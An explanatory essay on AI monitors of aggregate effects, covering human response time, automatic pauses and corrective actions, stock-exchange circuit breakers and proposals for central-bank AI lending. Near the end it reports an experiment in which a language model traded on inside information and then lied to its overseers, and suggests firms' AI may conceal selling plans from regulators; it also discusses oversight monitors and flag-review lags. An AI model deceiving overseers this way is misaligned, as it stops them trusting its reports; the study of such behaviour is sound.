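# AI monitoring of aggregate effects and human response time

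## Why people respond too late, and what a monitor could change

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps, such as booking travel, trading shares or writing software, with little supervision. Each agent works for a principal, which may be a person, a firm or a public body. When many agents work at the same time, their combined actions can produce a result that no principal asked for. Such a result, which no single actor chose or controls, is called an aggregate effect. People produce aggregate effects without software too, such as bank runs and traffic jams. AI agents can produce new ones within minutes or seconds, before anyone has noticed a problem. One proposed remedy is to have other AI systems monitor the agents' combined activity and warn people, pause the activity or act in people's place.

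Even when each principal controls its own AI, the principals together may not control the combined result. This is the aggregation problem. Suppose that ten thousand households each have an agent that charges the family car when electricity is cheapest. The agents all choose the same hour and overload the local grid. Each agent does what its household wants, and any household can switch its agent off at any moment. But a household that did so alone would lose its cheap electricity without preventing the overload.

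*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in general terms. It argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human work in each, and that methods of aligning individual AI systems (getting each system to do what its designers intend) are "not sufficient" to prevent this. According to the paper, the loss can continue even while every system meets its own local goals. It presents an argument about incentives rather than an experiment, and it concerns a slow loss of influence, not an emergency that unfolds in minutes.

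Some experimental evidence supports this. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews research in which populations of interacting agents developed shared conventions and strong collective biases, even though the individual agents had no such bias. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that such studies use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. So nobody has shown that flawless agents would make a bad group. The studies do support the claim that safety training for each agent does not guarantee good behaviour by the group. That claim is the one that matters in practice, because nobody has flawless agents to deploy.

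The principals may also be the last to learn of a collective harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents act for principals with divergent interests, an agent can contribute to a collective harm that its principal neither specified nor knew about. In the invented grid example, each household sees only its own car charging normally.

### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

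Response time is the time from the start of a harmful process until a human decision takes effect on it. It has three parts. Somebody must notice the process, somebody must decide what to do, and somebody must carry the decision out. People respond in time only if

noticing + deciding + carrying out < time until the harm is irreversible.

Whether people respond in time depends heavily on how fast a harmful process grows. Suppose one doubles in size every 10 minutes and becomes irreversible at 64 times its starting size. It reaches that size after six doublings, so people have 60 minutes to stop it. If they take 45 minutes to notice, 30 to decide and 5 to act, they finish after 80 minutes, when the process is already irreversible and 256 times its starting size.

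A monitor is a system that watches aggregate indicators rather than the conduct of one AI alone. If one is added to this example, it detects the process after 1 minute and alerts the people in charge. They still need 30 minutes to decide and 5 to act, so the response time falls to 36 minutes. By then the process has grown about twelvefold, but people can still stop it.

If the same process doubled every minute instead, the harm would become irreversible after six doublings, or 6 minutes. The monitor would still give its warning after 1 minute and people would still need 35 more, so their decision would take effect half an hour too late. A better monitor would not help, because even detecting the process the instant it began would save only 1 minute.

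If the human times stay fixed, people with the monitor succeed against any process that takes more than 6 minutes to double. Without it, they succeed only against processes that take more than 13 minutes and 20 seconds. The warning therefore changes the outcome only for processes with doubling times between those two figures.

People would probably notice the fast process in less than 45 minutes, because it grows large enough to see sooner, but they would still respond too late. After 45 minutes, the slow process is about 23 times its starting size. The fast one reaches that size in four and a half minutes, which leaves a minute and a half for work that takes 35 minutes. Building in more tolerance would not solve this either. To give people the 36 minutes they need when a process doubles every minute, the system would have to withstand growth to about 69 billion times the starting size.

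Real processes seldom double so neatly, but computer security provides measured examples of processes that leave people time to respond and processes that don't. Defenders measure "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to a second machine. The average is now 29 minutes and the fastest recorded case took 27 seconds, according to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated cyber defence. An alert and practised team might cope with the average, but not with the fastest case. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), which takes the 27-second figure from the security company CrowdStrike, calls it an "architectural impossibility" for a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act within such a window. That is plainly right about the 27-second window, but it goes a little far as a verdict on oversight in general, because defenders can usually still expel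 an intruder who has reached a second machine.

### Why deciding stays slow

Monitoring shortens the time people take to notice a problem but does not by itself shorten the time they take to decide what to do. In the few cases with published times, the delay after the warning can be much longer than the delay before it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that AI companies measure three lags: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag (a mark on activity that may be harmful), from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. It illustrates these lags with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it 3 minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours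 after that. Instant detection would therefore have saved at most 15 minutes. The third lag covers both deciding on a remedy and carrying it out, so the figures do not show which of the two took the time. The system was also monitoring individual agents rather than an aggregate effect, so the incident is evidence only about how quickly people act after a warning.

The volume of warnings makes delays worse, because a monitor that covers more activity produces more warnings without adding people who can judge them. Pistillo and colleagues report, from Anthropic's disclosures, that the company's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. After automated filtering and AI summaries, people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to clear them. This calculation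 is somewhat artificial, because flags from one incident would largely describe the same event and nobody would have to read them all. Pistillo and colleagues also acknowledge that reviewers could speed up in an emergency.

The people who receive the warnings are also poorly placed to judge them quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects the reasons from several decades of research on automation. People who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Agents generate plans, messages and records faster than anyone can read them. People who only watch a system also lose track of what is going on, which psychologists call a loss of situation awareness. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the core of this problem as an irony of automation, in which the more the machine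 does, the less prepared operators are when they have to step in. An alert reaches someone who was doing something else, and who spends a good part of the 30 minutes in the example finding out what has happened.

The monitor could send a diagnosis and a recommended response along with the warning, and people would then need less time to decide. But Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that people agree more readily with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. They recommend building deliberate points of friction into the interface, where the overseer has to stop and think. This friction may well improve the decision, but it takes up minutes that a fast process does not allow.

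Aggregate effects involve a further delay. A company can order changes to its own agents, but ten thousand households with ten thousand agents must first agree on what to do, unless someone already has the authority to decide for all of them. Collective control is the ability of the people affected to act together to notice an aggregate effect, decide what to do about it and change it. A monitor can help everyone notice the effect at once, but this may not bring them any closer to a decision.

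### Alert, pause and corrective action

A monitor can respond in three ways when an indicator reaches a set value, called its threshold. The responses differ in how much they leave to people.

An alert has no effect unless people decide to act on it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) defends leaving that decision to people for one special purpose, searching public sources for signs that an AI system has escaped its operators' control. In its scheme, AI makes the first pass through the material, and human analysts interpret what it finds and decide, so that the use of AI is "not a delegation of judgement". That seems too confident, because when people see only one flag in 2,000, the software that selects it has already made most of the judgements. The description holds only if somebody regularly checks what the software left out.

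A pause is an automatic stop or slowdown that leaves people to decide what happens next. It gives them more time to respond, whereas an alert reduces the time they take. In the fast version of the example, suppose the monitor reacts after 1 minute, when the process has doubled once, and slows it to one doubling every 10 minutes. Five doublings remain before the harm becomes irreversible, so people have 50 minutes for work that takes 35, and they succeed without working any faster. A complete stop would give them as long as they wanted.

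Pauses also have drawbacks. A false alarm halts useful activity, and some activities are dangerous to halt. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an agreed list of research priorities in AI safety, notes that when a system with a critical task such as driving is shut down, a specialised system has to take over. A pause also cannot undo what has already happened. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail where agents take consequential actions that nobody can reverse.

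A corrective action goes further, because the monitor itself changes the outcome, for example by lending money to a failing bank or expelling an agent from a market. No person decides during the event, so the response time no longer includes the 30 minutes of deciding. People write the rule beforehand and examine the result afterwards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in software security, describes how an organisation might do this responsibly. An accountable person defines an "action envelope" in advance, which sets out the class of actions that the machine may take at speed and their limits. One example is cutting off a computer that is leaking data. Every action in the envelope must be reversible on a timescale that the organisation can tolerate. Any other action needs human approval, and if it cannot wait for approval, the machine may not take it.

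Deciding in advance gives people time to think, but they must decide without knowing the particular emergency, so the result depends on whether they foresaw it. The requirement that responses be reversible is also harder to meet in an economy than in a computer network. An administrator can reconnect a computer in seconds, but an emergency loan is difficult to recover once the borrower has spent it, and an agent unjustly expelled from a market misses the trades that take place before it returns.

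### Knowledge and the power to intervene

Whichever of these a monitor does, its usefulness depends on what people can do with it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight with two requirements. Overseers need to know what the system is doing, what risks it creates and how they can intervene. They also need causal power, meaning the opportunity, ability and resources to stop, override or change what the system does. Monitoring serves the first requirement and intervention the second, in a loop where people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then watch the effect.

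Gaube and colleagues break both requirements down further. Knowledge requires that the relevant signs be available in time and that people identify them and read them correctly. Power requires that overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that the intervention be feasible in the situation. Failure at any of these points defeats oversight. The framework also covers slower forms of oversight, in which people study aggregate data over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain a system to prevent future harm. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before they are deployed.

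Aggregate effects tend to separate the two requirements, knowledge and power. In the grid example, each household fully controls one agent but doesn't know the total load, while an outside researcher with a good sensor might know the load but control none of the agents. The research agenda of Song and colleagues has a similar gap. For single AI systems, it lists ways to monitor and to intervene, including off-switches and override procedures. For the wider AI ecosystem, it mostly proposes ways to identify agents, trace the origin of models, and record usage and what agents did. These would supply knowledge, but an alert built on them achieves something only if it reaches a person or body with authority over all the agents involved, such as the operator of the grid or of a market.

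The same agenda lists human thinking speed as one of the natural limits on what systems people could control at all. This limit is the strongest reason to let a monitor pause or correct systems without waiting for a person. The objection is that such a monitor is itself a delegate, a system that acts for others with some discretion, so the people affected may control it no better than they controlled the agents it watches. We can ask in each case whether they do, and which arrangements make the difference, beginning with the stock exchanges that have paused trading automatically for decades.

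## Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges

Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges have acted on a whole system at machine speed for longer than any other monitor. These halts, also called circuit breakers, pause trading when prices move too far. US exchanges adopted the first market-wide halts in 1988, a year after a crash in which share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Such a crash is an aggregate effect, because each seller may have a good reason to sell but none of them chooses the collapse.

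These monitors use simple rules, not AI. A computer stops trading when a price crosses a fixed number. It cannot work out why prices are falling, and it misses any trouble that does not show up in the price. Exchanges also have an indicator that everyone accepts and that changes many times a second, and the authority to stop everyone trading on them at once. Most overseers of AI agents would lack these advantages. So the record shows what a pause can do under favourable conditions, and mostly against trading programs much simpler than today's AI agents.

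### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account of this "Flash Crash" is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and securities. It begins with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Traders use the E-Mini to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall in it.

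At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

The program sold faster when trading volume was high, on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. In the four minutes from 2:41, the E-Mini fell by about 3%. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts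 but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then the standing orders to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price was more than 5% lower than at 2:41.

At 2:45:28, CME Group's exchange automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds under a safeguard called stop logic. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop logic pauses the market when a chain of these orders would carry the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while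 the price was climbing.

The five-second pause was too short for a person to find out what was happening, let alone decide what to do, but it was long enough for trading software to submit new orders. The rapid exchange of contracts stopped while buy orders accumulated, so sellers had more buyers when trading resumed. According to the CFTC and SEC, such a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and lets algorithms reset their parameters. It could work without a human decision because the E-Mini's shortage of buyers was temporary. If investors had learned that American companies were worth much less, the pause would only have delayed the fall in price.

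We can't be sure that the pause caused the recovery. In testimony, CME Group pointed out that the E-Mini and the equivalent shares had moved almost together until the pause, after which the E-Mini stopped falling while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME Group (2010) cited the episode when it urged regulators to require brief pauses in other markets. But the exchange was assessing its own safeguard, and stop logic is designed to operate at extreme prices, from which a rebound is fairly likely anyway. The timing still suggests that the pause helped, because the price turned within seconds of it, while the large seller was still selling.

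The cause of the crash is more contentious. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants rejected the official explanation and denied that the mutual fund's sale was to blame. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini with orders that he meant to cancel, and US authorities argued that he had contributed to the crash. The regulators took almost five months to produce their findings, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates to 30 September 2010. Stop logic did not need to identify the cause, but a person responding to an alert that afternoon would have faced that question, on which experts still disagreed months later.

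The pause protected only the market in which it took place. Over the 20 minutes from 2:40, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, some of which had gone through at a penny and others at $100,000. The market-wide halt did not take effect, because its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and the Dow fell by a little over 9%.

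### Price bands and market-wide halts

Regulators responded with a rule that, from June 2010, paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 a more refined rule, "limit up-limit down", began to replace it. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how the newer rule works.

Computers calculate the average price of each share over the previous five minutes and set a price band around it. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% in each direction for large companies and 10% for most others, and cheaper shares have wider bands. If a large company's average price is $25, nobody may trade its shares below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest price that any buyer will pay rises to the top, a 15-second waiting period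 begins. If nobody fills or cancels that order in time, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

The waiting period filters out most disturbances. In 2025 there were 97,195 waiting periods and 10,763 pauses, so about eight in nine waiting periods ended without a pause. The median trading day had 37 pauses. Pauses rose 22% from 8,787 in 2024, but the LULD Plan Operating Committee saw no need to recalibrate the bands. Its evidence consists of event counts and volatility measures, which show how often the rule operates and in which shares but can't show whether it got investors better prices.

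The bands move with the price, so they miss gradual changes while catching sudden ones. If a large company's shares lose 1% a minute, the five-minute average stays only about 2.5% above the current price, or slightly more when the calculation lags, and the price never reaches the bottom of the band. After half an hour, the shares have lost 26% of their value and trading has not paused.

The market-wide halt covers part of this gap, because it depends on the fall from the previous day's close. Regulators revised it together with the price bands. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day at any hour. Unlike the five-second pause in 2010, these halts give people time to read the news, telephone one another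 and change their instructions.

### Too many pauses at once: 24 August 2015

The reforms had their first serious test on Monday 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, reports that before the market opened, the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 had fallen by more than 5% since Friday, and the E-Mini had dropped as far as its rules allowed. In the first 15 minutes of regular trading, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below Friday's close.

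The SEC counted 1,278 automatic trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Only 220 of them affected ordinary shares. The other 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three halts each. Most of these products were funds that own many shares and are themselves traded like a share.

A fund of this kind normally trades close to the value of the shares it owns, because professional dealers profit from any gap. If the fund is cheaper than its shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares, which brings the two prices together. To do this, they must know what the shares are worth. But many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, because the exchange's procedures slowed the opening when prices were far from Friday's. Almost half of the exchange's listings had not opened by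 9:40, according to Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) in *US Equity Market Structure*, an analysis by the fund manager BlackRock. Halts then interrupted trading in some of the shares that had opened.

This could also halt trading in a fund. In a hypothetical example, a fund's shares were worth $100 on Friday. Half of its holdings are now trading 4% lower, so they are worth $48. The rest have not opened, and a dealer thinks they could open anywhere from Friday's price to 20% below it, so they are worth between $40 and $50. The whole fund is therefore worth between $88 and $98, and a cautious dealer bids $88. At that hour in 2015, the band for such a fund extended 10% from its reference price, so nobody could trade below $90. An owner desperate to sell lowers the asking price to $90 but finds no buyer, and after 15 seconds trading in the fund stops.

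Every pause in this example follows the rules and could be sensible for that share or fund alone, but together the pauses remove the prices that dealers need to bring the fund back to its proper value. Global X, a company that sells such funds, says that some traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings. The bands could not prevent this because each reopening produced a new reference price, and the computers then set a new band around it.

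The pauses also delayed the recovery. A fund that had reopened far too low had to rise quickly to reach its proper value, and so hit the top of its band. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, calculated from the SEC's data that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Novick and colleagues similarly count 773 halts at the top of a band and 505 at the bottom. Dealers could have helped by taking part in the auctions that restart trading after a halt. But SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* records that Eric Noll, the head of a brokerage firm, told the committee they often stayed out, which he believed perpetuated the cycle.

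Missing share prices cannot explain everything, though. InvestmentNews reports that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the rival Nasdaq exchange, was extremely volatile although all Nasdaq shares opened on time, and that 80% of exchange-traded products never paused. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy traced the pauses in funds to a surge of trading that coincided with a withdrawal by the dealers who normally stand ready to buy and sell. Late openings and halts probably contributed to that withdrawal, but so would fear on a morning when the whole market was falling. Business Recorder does credit the rules with preventing a repeat of the mass cancellation of trades that followed the Flash Crash.

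The market-wide halt would have stopped trading in shares and funds together, but the S&P 500 did not fall by the 7% needed to trigger it. This was partly because the index's publisher counts a share that has not yet opened at its last price, which that morning was Friday's close. The delayed openings therefore made the index understate the market's fall.

ICI, the fund industry's association, identified a defect that was easier to repair. The rules did not require exchanges to restart trading in the same way after a pause. Nearly a year later, Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reported on the exchanges' efforts to agree on a procedure. In January 2017, the SEC approved a rule that makes other exchanges wait to resume trading a share until its main exchange has reopened it.

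### China's circuit breaker and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index fell by 5% early in the afternoon. Trading stopped, then resumed, and the loss reached 7% only about six minutes later. On Thursday 7 January the index passed both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

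A likely explanation is that the rule gave people a reason to hurry. In an ordinary market, an investor who wants to sell sometime that day can wait. If the market is down 5% and will close if it falls 7%, the same investor may have only minutes left, and knows that everyone else is in the same position. They all sell at once, and the price reaches the threshold because they expected it to. Economists call this the magnet effect, an aggregate effect that the monitor itself produces.

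Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described the mechanism with a theoretical model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Traders in the model trade earlier when a halt seems near, which can make the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a whole market, in which the prospect of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile as they near the threshold.

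The evidence from real markets is less uniform. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far a share's price could move in a day. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit but saw only weak signs of acceleration towards the lower limit, the one that matters in a crash. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) examined the pauses that US exchanges introduced for individual shares after the Flash Crash. Traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. Pauses also interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility rose afterwards.

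A circuit breaker may set off a rush to sell, but the risk depends on its design. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, in a market where daily falls of 5% had been fairly common the previous summer. The selling also had other causes. The CSI 300 lost about a fifth of its value over January, and a little under half of that loss came after the regulator had suspended the rule.

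### The halts of March 2020

The first two thresholds in the US rule are six percentage points apart, at falls of 7% and 13%. The rule was tested when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time, but the index never reached the second threshold. On 16 March it came within a percentage point, at about 12% below the previous close. If a threshold always attracted prices, the second one should have drawn the index down to it that day.

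The halts gave people time to find a useful response, but they did not end the decline. On three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, with losses for the day of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12%. On 18 March it closed above that level, down 5.2%. One would expect further losses after a halt when prices are falling because of bad news rather than a momentary lack of buyers. The market reached its lowest point on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced a vast expansion of its lending and bond purchases.

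A working group of exchanges and other financial firms reviewed the four halts and concluded in 2021 that they had calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended no change to the thresholds or the length of the pauses, and the SEC made the rules permanent in 2022. The group's conclusion seems reasonable, but its members were judging a system that their own industry runs. They also had evidence from only four days in a single crisis, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

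### Who sets the thresholds

The price bands are the responsibility of a committee with one representative from each US stock exchange and one from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The committee proposes changes, and the SEC publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them. Exchanges earn money from trading, so they have some reason to prefer rules that seldom interrupt it, and the SEC's power to reject changes is the main protection against exchanges shaping the rules in their own interest.

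This procedure is much slower than the markets it governs. The exchanges submitted their plan for price bands in April 2011, 11 months after the Flash Crash. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019, almost nine years after the crash. The long trial helped in some ways, because it included August 2015 and allowed the exchanges to change how they restart trading. But during those years investors depended on thresholds that the exchanges were still learning about.

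The latest change, which adds overnight price bands, went faster. Several exchanges plan to trade shares overnight from 6 December 2026. They asked for the bands on 27 May, and the SEC approved them 70 days later. Existing overnight trading makes up only about 0.9% of share volume but has more than quadrupled in a year, according to an SEC staff analysis cited in Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

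The new bands are much looser than the daytime ones. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), they will generally lie 20% beyond the day's closing price or the last sizeable trade as of 7:45 p.m., whichever leaves more room. For a share that closes at $1 or more, they must also allow a move of at least $3 in each direction, so a $10 share could lose almost 30% without reaching its band. Nobody may trade outside the bands, but reaching one will not pause trading automatically. A share's main exchange may decide to halt it, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the night. The SEC defends this on the ground that trading can resume in a later session, when there are likely to be more buyers and sellers. From 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., when the fewest people are watching, a pause will therefore depend on the exchange's judgement.

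The exchanges describe these bands as a temporary first phase and have promised to report on the results before proposing final ones. They chose 20% because private overnight trading systems already use that figure. The public can read the proposal, the SEC's reasons and the committee's annual reports, and anyone with a record of the day's prices can check whether a particular pause followed the rule. The SEC received no comments on the overnight bands during the comment period.

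## Central banks with their own AI and automatic crisis lending

A trading halt stops sales but does not supply money. In a banking crisis, firms may need cash the same day to repay depositors and lenders who want their money back. A bank that closes instead confirms their fears. Central banks can create money, so they lend in emergencies when nobody else will. They have mostly decided on such loans case by case, often in committee.

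In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), the economist Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that committees will be too slow once banks and funds leave their own decisions to AI. They predict in the paper, published in the Journal of Financial Stability in 2025, that crises which used to unfold over days or weeks could take minutes or hours. They want central banks to acquire their own AI systems and to arrange some crisis lending that starts without a human decision. Such lending is a corrective action in the terms used so far.

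The prediction is inferred from firms' incentives rather than measured. In a falling market, the first firm to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so every firm wants to act before the others, and AI can act sooner than people. The Flash Crash showed how fast even simple trading programs can move a market. But people can also withdraw money quickly by phone. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Crises can already move fast, so the case for quicker lending does not depend entirely on AI, though AI would speed them up further.

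### Run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann adapt a standard economic model of currency attacks and bank runs. After a shock, every investor must choose whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. The model uses these symbols:

- a is the share of investors who run, from 0 to 1.
- θ (theta) is the resilience of the financial system. A crisis occurs when a reaches θ.
- c is the cost of staying, such as interest on the money that an investor borrowed to hold an asset.
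- b is what staying pays, before that cost, if there is no crisis. It is larger than c.
- µ (mu) is the share of investors that are AI systems.
- p is the probability that a human who tries to run gets out in time. AI systems always get out.
- θ* is the critical level of resilience, below which a crisis occurs.

An investor who stays gains b − c if the system holds and loses c if it does not. An investor who leaves gets zero either way. Staying is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the system holds is at least c/b. If c/b is 0.5, that probability must be at least 50%.

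That chance depends on what the other investors do. Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor sees a slightly different estimate and runs if it is below some cut-off. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether most others have seen higher or lower estimates, and in this type of model regards every possible size of run as equally likely.

Suppose first that everyone who tries to run gets out. The run can then have any size from 0 to 1, so the probability that it stays below θ is simply θ. The investor at the cut-off is indifferent when θ equals c/b, which makes the critical level 0.5. But if some humans are too slow, the run cannot become so large. A failed attempt has the same result as staying, so the largest possible run is the share of investors able to get out, (1 − µ)p + µ. The critical level shrinks in proportion:

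θ* = (c/b)[(1 − µ)p + µ]

With c/b = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Share of AI investors (µ) | θ* if p = 0.6 | θ* if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A system with a resilience of 0.35, whose human investors get out 60% of the time, survives the shock if all investors are human but collapses on the same bad news if half of them are AI. If every level of resilience from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the probability of a crisis would rise from 30% with no AI investors to 50% with only AI investors. If humans got out 90% of the time, the same change would add only five percentage points.

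Danielsson and Uthemann describe two further effects. First, AI may estimate θ more accurately than people do. This doesn't change θ*, but fewer investors run by mistake when the system is sound, and nearly all of them run when it is not. Second, AI systems may rely on the same data and similar designs. If shared information is precise enough compared with each investor's private information, the same facts can lead everyone to stay or everyone to run, depending on what they expect the others to do.

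### Gaps in the model

The model has no time variable. Speed affects the result only through p, the chance that a human gets out, so the formula can show that AI makes crises more likely but not that it shortens them from weeks to minutes.

The model also leaves out the race to be first. An investor who runs gets zero whether they leave first or last, while in the paper's verbal argument the order of departure matters enormously. Including the race would probably make runs more likely, so the model may understate the danger. The paper also claims that the presence of slower humans makes AI more likely to start a run. The formula implies the opposite, because θ* is highest when no humans are left.

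The model also has no buyers, although Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI could calm markets after a small shock by buying what others sell in panic. They expect AI to reduce everyday fluctuations while making rare collapses worse. That is plausible, but they do not estimate b, c or p from data, and the numbers in the table are invented. The model is a reason to worry about a market full of fast investors, but a central bank can't use it to judge how close any real market is to a crisis.

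### An authority's AI that questions firms' AI

Central banks and regulators learn about firms mostly from periodic reports, data files and conversations with staff. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes direct links through which an authority's AI could question the AI systems of private firms. It could ask how each would react to a fall in prices or to a planned intervention, add up the answers, and then ask the firms how they would react to the combined result.

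A made-up example shows why the second question matters. Bad news lowers share prices by 8%. The authority's AI asks the firms' systems how much they would sell, and the total is $40 billion. If every $10 billion of sales lowers prices by another percentage point, prices would fall by 12% in all. The authority asks again about a 12% fall, and the firms would now sell $60 billion, which makes the fall 14%. If the firms always sell $5 billion for each percentage point that prices fall, further rounds settle at a 16% fall and $80 billion of sales. A single round would have missed a quarter of that fall. The authority can then repeat the exercise with an offer of emergency loans. If the offer halves what firms would sell at each price, the fall settles at just under 11%.

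The Bank of England has done something similar more slowly. In its "system-wide exploratory scenario", completed in 2024, it asked financial firms how they would respond to a severe shock. Danielsson and Uthemann think such an exercise could run much faster over AI links, with more than two rounds and less work for the firms.

The results would depend on how reliable the firms' answers are. A firm that plans to sell first has a reason to hide it, and its AI may do so without being told to. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a language model, told to obey securities law and maximise profit, traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers. Even an honest exchange could do damage during a crisis, because a question about a 20% fall reveals what the central bank is worried about. An authority could perhaps hide urgent questions among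 thousands of routine ones. It would also need to compare firms' earlier answers with what they did in smaller shocks.

Several authorities would also have to cooperate, since each holds data that it cannot legally share. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend federated learning, in which each authority trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares only the model's numerical settings. Researchers have reconstructed training data from shared model updates in some experiments, so Danielsson and Uthemann are overconfident in considering it practically impossible to recover the data from those settings.

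### A register of AI use

A register would be less demanding for firms. Each firm would record which AI systems it uses, which departments use them, who supplied them and what data they were trained on. An authority could then see that many banks manage their cash with the same supplier's model, which no bank can see from its own records. Danielsson and Uthemann regard cash management as the most important entry, because it is where a bank decides to withdraw money from others. The liquidity coverage ratio, an international standard, requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, but AI could make withdrawals faster than regulators expected when they wrote the rule.

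The register would matter even more if Danielsson and Uthemann are right that AI calms markets day to day. A monitor that only watched price movements would show less danger while the risk of a collapse grew. Knowing that twenty banks run the same model might be a better warning, although that alone would not show when a collapse will come.

### Lending promised in advance

Danielsson and Uthemann propose two forms of automatic lending. In the simpler one, banks gain immediate access to central-bank cash and securities when a market indicator crosses a published threshold. Large funds and other non-bank firms might need access too. In the more ambitious one, the central bank's AI chooses the remedy during the emergency. It tests possible interventions through its links with firms and carries out the best one, either by itself or under the supervision of a person who can step in.

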